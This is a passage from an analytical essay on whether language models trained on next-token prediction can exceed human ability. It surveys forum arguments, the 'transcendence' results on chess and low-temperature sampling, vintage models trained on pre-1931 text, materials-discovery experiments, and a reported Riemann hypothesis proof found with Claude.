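For the same reason, superhuman next-token prediction is not general intelligence. One EA Forum commenter gave the example of a sentence beginning "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Someone testing a model's knowledge cares whether it predicts "Kenya" next, but the loss counts that word no more heavily than "rainy" or "capital". A model can therefore beat people on average through thousands of small advantages on ordinary words and still be worse at the few tokens that require thought. GPT-2 passed human level at the task it was trained on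 without acquiring anything like the abilities in Yudkowsky's examples.

### Forecasting research and events

A better test of those abilities would use only the hard tokens. In a footnote, DragonGod predicts that sufficiently capable models should be able to predict research write-ups. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) describes a way to measure something close to this. A model reads part of a technical paper and writes a forecast of what comes next. A second model then assigns a probability to the actual continuation, once with the forecast and once without it. If the forecast contains information about the continuation, the probability should be higher with it.

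In the main test, a model forecasts the rest of an equation. A string that only repeated the paper's notation might also help the second model, so Ranard compares forecasts with recent text from the paper. The method needs no human grading, and it measures a forecast's value in the same units as predictive loss. However, completing an equation is mostly derivation, since the earlier mathematics may settle the answer. Predicting the result of an experiment is a harder test of DragonGod's claim, because the result depends on facts about the world that a paper's introduction may not contain.

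News events are closer to that case. Yudkowsky suggested in 2023 that perhaps no human would be smart enough to predict the next event in some news stories, and AI systems have become very good at forecasting news events. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports meeting a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Another founder's system was beating the stock market by 25%, and had beaten Kalshi and its rival Polymarket by similar margins. To profit like this, a system has to forecast better than the combined judgement of the people betting against it. Commercial forecasting systems probably rely on models that have had post-training, though, so their success is only indirect evidence about text prediction.

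## Whether a superhuman predictor gives superhuman answers

A base model continues text, and the likeliest continuation need not be the best answer the model could give. A commenter under DragonGod's post imagined asking a language model about a physics experiment that nobody has done yet. The model would use superhuman ability to discover how physics really works, but its answer would only be what people would write "given the experimental results". The commenter called this smart but not dangerous, and saw danger if the model predicted the output of a superintelligence. To do that, it would have to ignore that superintelligences don't exist while being clever enough to predict one.

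Another commenter thought a system like the one in the example would already be "extremely dangerous". In this commenter's view, even if the quirks of its training kept its output at a human level, it would have every ability needed to destroy humanity and would lack only agency. The first commenter then claimed only that such a model probably wouldn't destroy the world if people used it carefully and had overlooked nothing.

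The words "given the experimental results" matter more than either of them acknowledged, because a model that knew the laws of physics would give a superhuman answer or a human one depending on what the supposed writer of the text would have known. If the prompt looks like the start of a physics paper, whose author would already know the outcome, the model would continue with the correct measurement, in ordinary human prose, before anyone had made it. If the prompt is a forum question about what the experiment will find, the most likely continuation is a human guess.

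### Two cases for a ceiling on output

An EA Forum essay of December 2023 argues that base models naturally scale to somewhere near human level and not far beyond it. According to the essay, a base model's skill at law or strategic advice comes from emulating human writing, so progress should slow as the answers approach the best human ones. Skills that belong to the training process, such as picking up patterns in language, are an exception because the model isn't copying them from anyone. The essay is responding to the common argument that nothing is special about human ability, so an AI approaching it quickly will probably surpass it.

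The author accepts much of what DragonGod says about knowledge. A perfect predictor of human writing would probably hold a great deal of unstated knowledge about the world, possibly more than humanity has, and people might be able to extract some of it. But this would probably fail for radically different technology, because a document that begins to describe a radically new science is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a true account, and a good predictor would continue it as one of those.

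The other essay, on LessWrong, describes a model with enough capacity to simulate someone with an IQ of 1000, if such a number means anything. As a base model, it would never do so, because nobody like that wrote any of its training text. It would instead portray ordinary people extremely accurately. The author allows one superhuman skill, which is that the model could write in a single pass text as good as the encyclopedia articles and scientific papers that groups of people spend weeks editing.

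The author guesses that good prompting and further training might raise the model's IQ to about 240. To go further, developers would need models at that level to write a new internet's worth of training text. If a mind 2.4 times as capable needs 2.4 times as much text, and each token costs 2.4 times as much to produce, the new text would cost 2.4², or about 5.8, times as much as the old internet's text under the same assumptions, and each later step would multiply the cost again.

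These figures deserve little weight, since IQ ranks people against each other and "2.4 times as intelligent" has no clear meaning. The point about missing examples doesn't depend on them. One commenter replied, much as DragonGod would, that predicting even an ordinary social media post from next year could take superhuman models of politics and economics. The author later added an important exception. In mathematics, and perhaps programming, computers can check answers easily, so developers could generate training data that takes a model far past human level. A model trained that way would no longer be learning only to predict what people write.

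### Beating every source by imitating them all

Even a model trained only to imitate can outperform the best writer it imitates, if it imitates many writers at once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this "transcendence" and worked out when it happens in their paper *Transcendence*.

Suppose there are k sources, all facing the same inputs and all sampled equally often. Write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that source i gives answer y to input x. A perfect imitator learns the average of the sources:

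f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Let R be the average score of answers drawn from a set of probabilities. The imitator's score is then the average of the sources' scores:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

Under these conditions, a perfect imitator that samples answers directly from its predictions can't do better on average than its best source, because its average performance is a weighted average of its sources' performance.

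Lowering the sampling temperature can get around this. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature near 0 almost always selects the most probable answer. For example, if chess players each find the best move 60% of the time and spread their errors evenly over eight bad moves, at 5% each, a model of these players is right 60% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, this rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 8 × 0.0025), or about 95%, and near 0 it approaches 100%. In effect, the model takes a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works even with a single source, if that source's errors are random.

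The vote gives the wrong answer when the sources make the same mistake more often than they answer correctly. If every player falls for the same trap 60% of the time and finds the best move 40% of the time, the model plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and almost never at temperatures near 0.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on the written moves of online chess games, without providing a board or the rules. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

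Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, as one would expect if the model was mainly avoiding blunders. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players involves more than random errors. Consistent with this, players in the higher-rated games chose less varied moves. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

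In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish the majority vote, which they call skill denoising, from two other ways a model can beat every source it learned from. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, and trained models on paragraphs by simulated experts who each knew only part of it. When 100 experts were each right about only a fifth of the facts but made different errors, a model at temperature 0 answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert.

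In skill selection, the model benefits because people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are always right in their own field and right half the time in the other's, so each averages 75% across both. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the doctor 90% of the medical text, the model is right 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the time, even at temperature 1. The earlier theorem doesn't rule this out, because the model doesn't sample the two equally on each subject. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, yet models became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects.

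Skill generalization is the closest of the three to the novel inferences DragonGod expects. It requires the model to combine facts that no single expert knows together. For example, one expert might know which town an inventor was born in, another might know who founded that town, and the model has to say who founded the inventor's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of combining facts within one expert's field. The model learned nearly all the separate facts but correctly answered only 34% of questions that combined facts from different fields. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%.

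More varied phrasing in the training text raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%, though each step was then something one of the experts knew. So a model can know two facts and still often fail to draw the conclusion they imply, at least when it is this small. Preliminary experiments suggested that larger models would do only a little better. Abreu and colleagues add that none of their three categories covers the discovery of a new skill.

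### Looking for discoveries

Asking a modern model to repeat a historical discovery is a poor test, because its training data may describe the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment that shows the problem. A 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two rival theories was a reinterpretation. In one case, the right answer was Einstein's relativity rather than Lorentz's aether theory. The model was right 87% of the time with the names included and 48% with them removed, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment had only five cases, two of them invented, and the model got relativity right every time even without the names.

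Vintage language models avoid the problem in principle. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer in Alan Turing's 1936 paper. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

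So far they have reported a more modest test. They showed vintage models a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. All the correct programs were one-liners or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was shown the code for a cipher that shifts each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly as the models got larger, but models trained on the modern web, which contains a lot of code, did far better.

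These models are still too weak for a failure to be much evidence against DragonGod's view. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that talkie scored about the same on a test of everyday common sense as the largest GPT-2, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters. Poor scans are partly responsible. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on text transcribed by people, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They planned to release a GPT-3-level successor in summer 2026, and estimated that they could collect enough old text for a model like the original ChatGPT. In September 2026, the benchmark *Chronologic* (2026) still used the 13-billion-parameter version.

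A success would also need careful checking, because later facts leak into the training text. Talkie has picked up some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues trained a model on text up to 1913, but it had still learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a journal volume catalogued under the year the series began instead of the volume's own year.

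Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closer to the Einstein test. It has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes further training on physics texts, followed by reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model was rewarded for reasoning about why the old physics failed. Someone who already knew where the old theory failed chose these observations, so any success is hard to attribute to text prediction. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900's instruction training used answers written by modern models.

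Another approach is to test recent models on even more recent discoveries. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) took two models whose knowledge ended in mid-2024 and trained them further on a database of materials. The models were given chemical elements, some target properties and a partial description of the crystal, and had to produce the exact formula of a material that first appeared in the database after November 2024. They succeeded in some cases, though a material can be new to a database without being new to science. Both models had also had post-training, so this is again indirect evidence about base models.

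The models found more materials when more of the training examples came from combinations of elements that appeared only once. The researchers tested only one of the models on unseen materials from the older database, and both its discoveries and its false formulas increased. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain why the two increase together. If a fraction γ of a model's plausible but unseen proposals are true, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among them is γ/(1 − γ). For example, if one proposal in ten is true, the model produces nine false ones for each discovery.

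Sampling 16 proposals at temperature 1 yielded many more materials than taking a single answer at the lowest temperature. In chess, a low temperature helped because it removed errors from moves that players already knew how to make. But a discovery may be among the model's less probable answers, so making many attempts helps, as long as someone can tell which one is right.

### What post-training changes

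Today's strongest models have all had post-training, so they are not language models in DragonGod's sense. Post-training undermines the argument for a ceiling on their output, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof whether or not any human would have written it, which removes the incentive to imitate human limitations. It also makes these models' achievements ambiguous as evidence for DragonGod's view, since the ability may have come from either pretraining or post-training.

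Suppose a base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a valid proof on each attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, it would have about a 63% chance of writing at least one. Reinforcement learning could make that proof the model's usual answer, and much of the credit would belong to text prediction. If the base model would practically never produce the proof, reinforcement learning might still lead to it by rewarding easier successes first and building on them, but the result would be much weaker evidence of what a model can learn from prediction. Comparing the trained model with many samples from its base model helps distinguish these cases, provided the number of samples is far too small for blind search to succeed.

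Results from the vintage models suggest that post-training can bring out a lot of factual knowledge that a model already has. Luo and colleagues asked models about historical events from before their cutoff dates and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some other correct detail. The base version of talkie managed this for 2.9% of events and the chat version for 34.5%. Some of talkie's post-training used encyclopedias and a modern model as a judge, so it may have added some knowledge. Luo and colleagues' own model gives clearer evidence. Training it on about 1,000 question-and-answer examples raised the share of events it could say something correct about, ignoring the year, from 6.1% to 20.5%. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it most of those events.

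*Chronologic* shows a similar gap between recognising good answers and writing them. When the test compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, the base version of talkie did best in every category. When the models had to write the answers, it scored 1.5 on filling gaps in passages, against 85.8 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The first result partly reflects style, since a model trained on old books gives higher probabilities to old-fashioned prose. Even so, judging talkie only by its written answers would badly underestimate what it had learned.

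These results concern facts that people had already written down, so they don't establish that a base model contains hidden solutions to problems nobody has solved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A commenter on Cleo Nardo's 2022 post imagined prompting a model for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Every claimed proof at the time of the comment was wrong or unconfirmed, so even a predictor that could find a real proof might well continue the prompt with a flawed one.

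A better prompt might have avoided this. Just as a chess record can give the winner before the moves, a document could begin with a proof checker's report that every step is valid and then give the proof. If a perfect predictor treated the report as genuine, it would have to continue with a valid proof. It might instead treat the document as fiction, as one would expect from the EA Forum essay.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). Four days later, Humphries (2026) wrote in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that the proof checker Lean could verify the proof but that human experts had yet to understand it. Claude, which began by learning to predict human text, had helped produce a proof that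 no human had written.

Mathematics is also the LessWrong essay's main exception to its ceiling, because a computer can check the answers. In "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Alpöge guided the approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude has also had post-training. To credit the proof to text prediction alone, someone would have to get it from Claude's base model without a mathematician's help.
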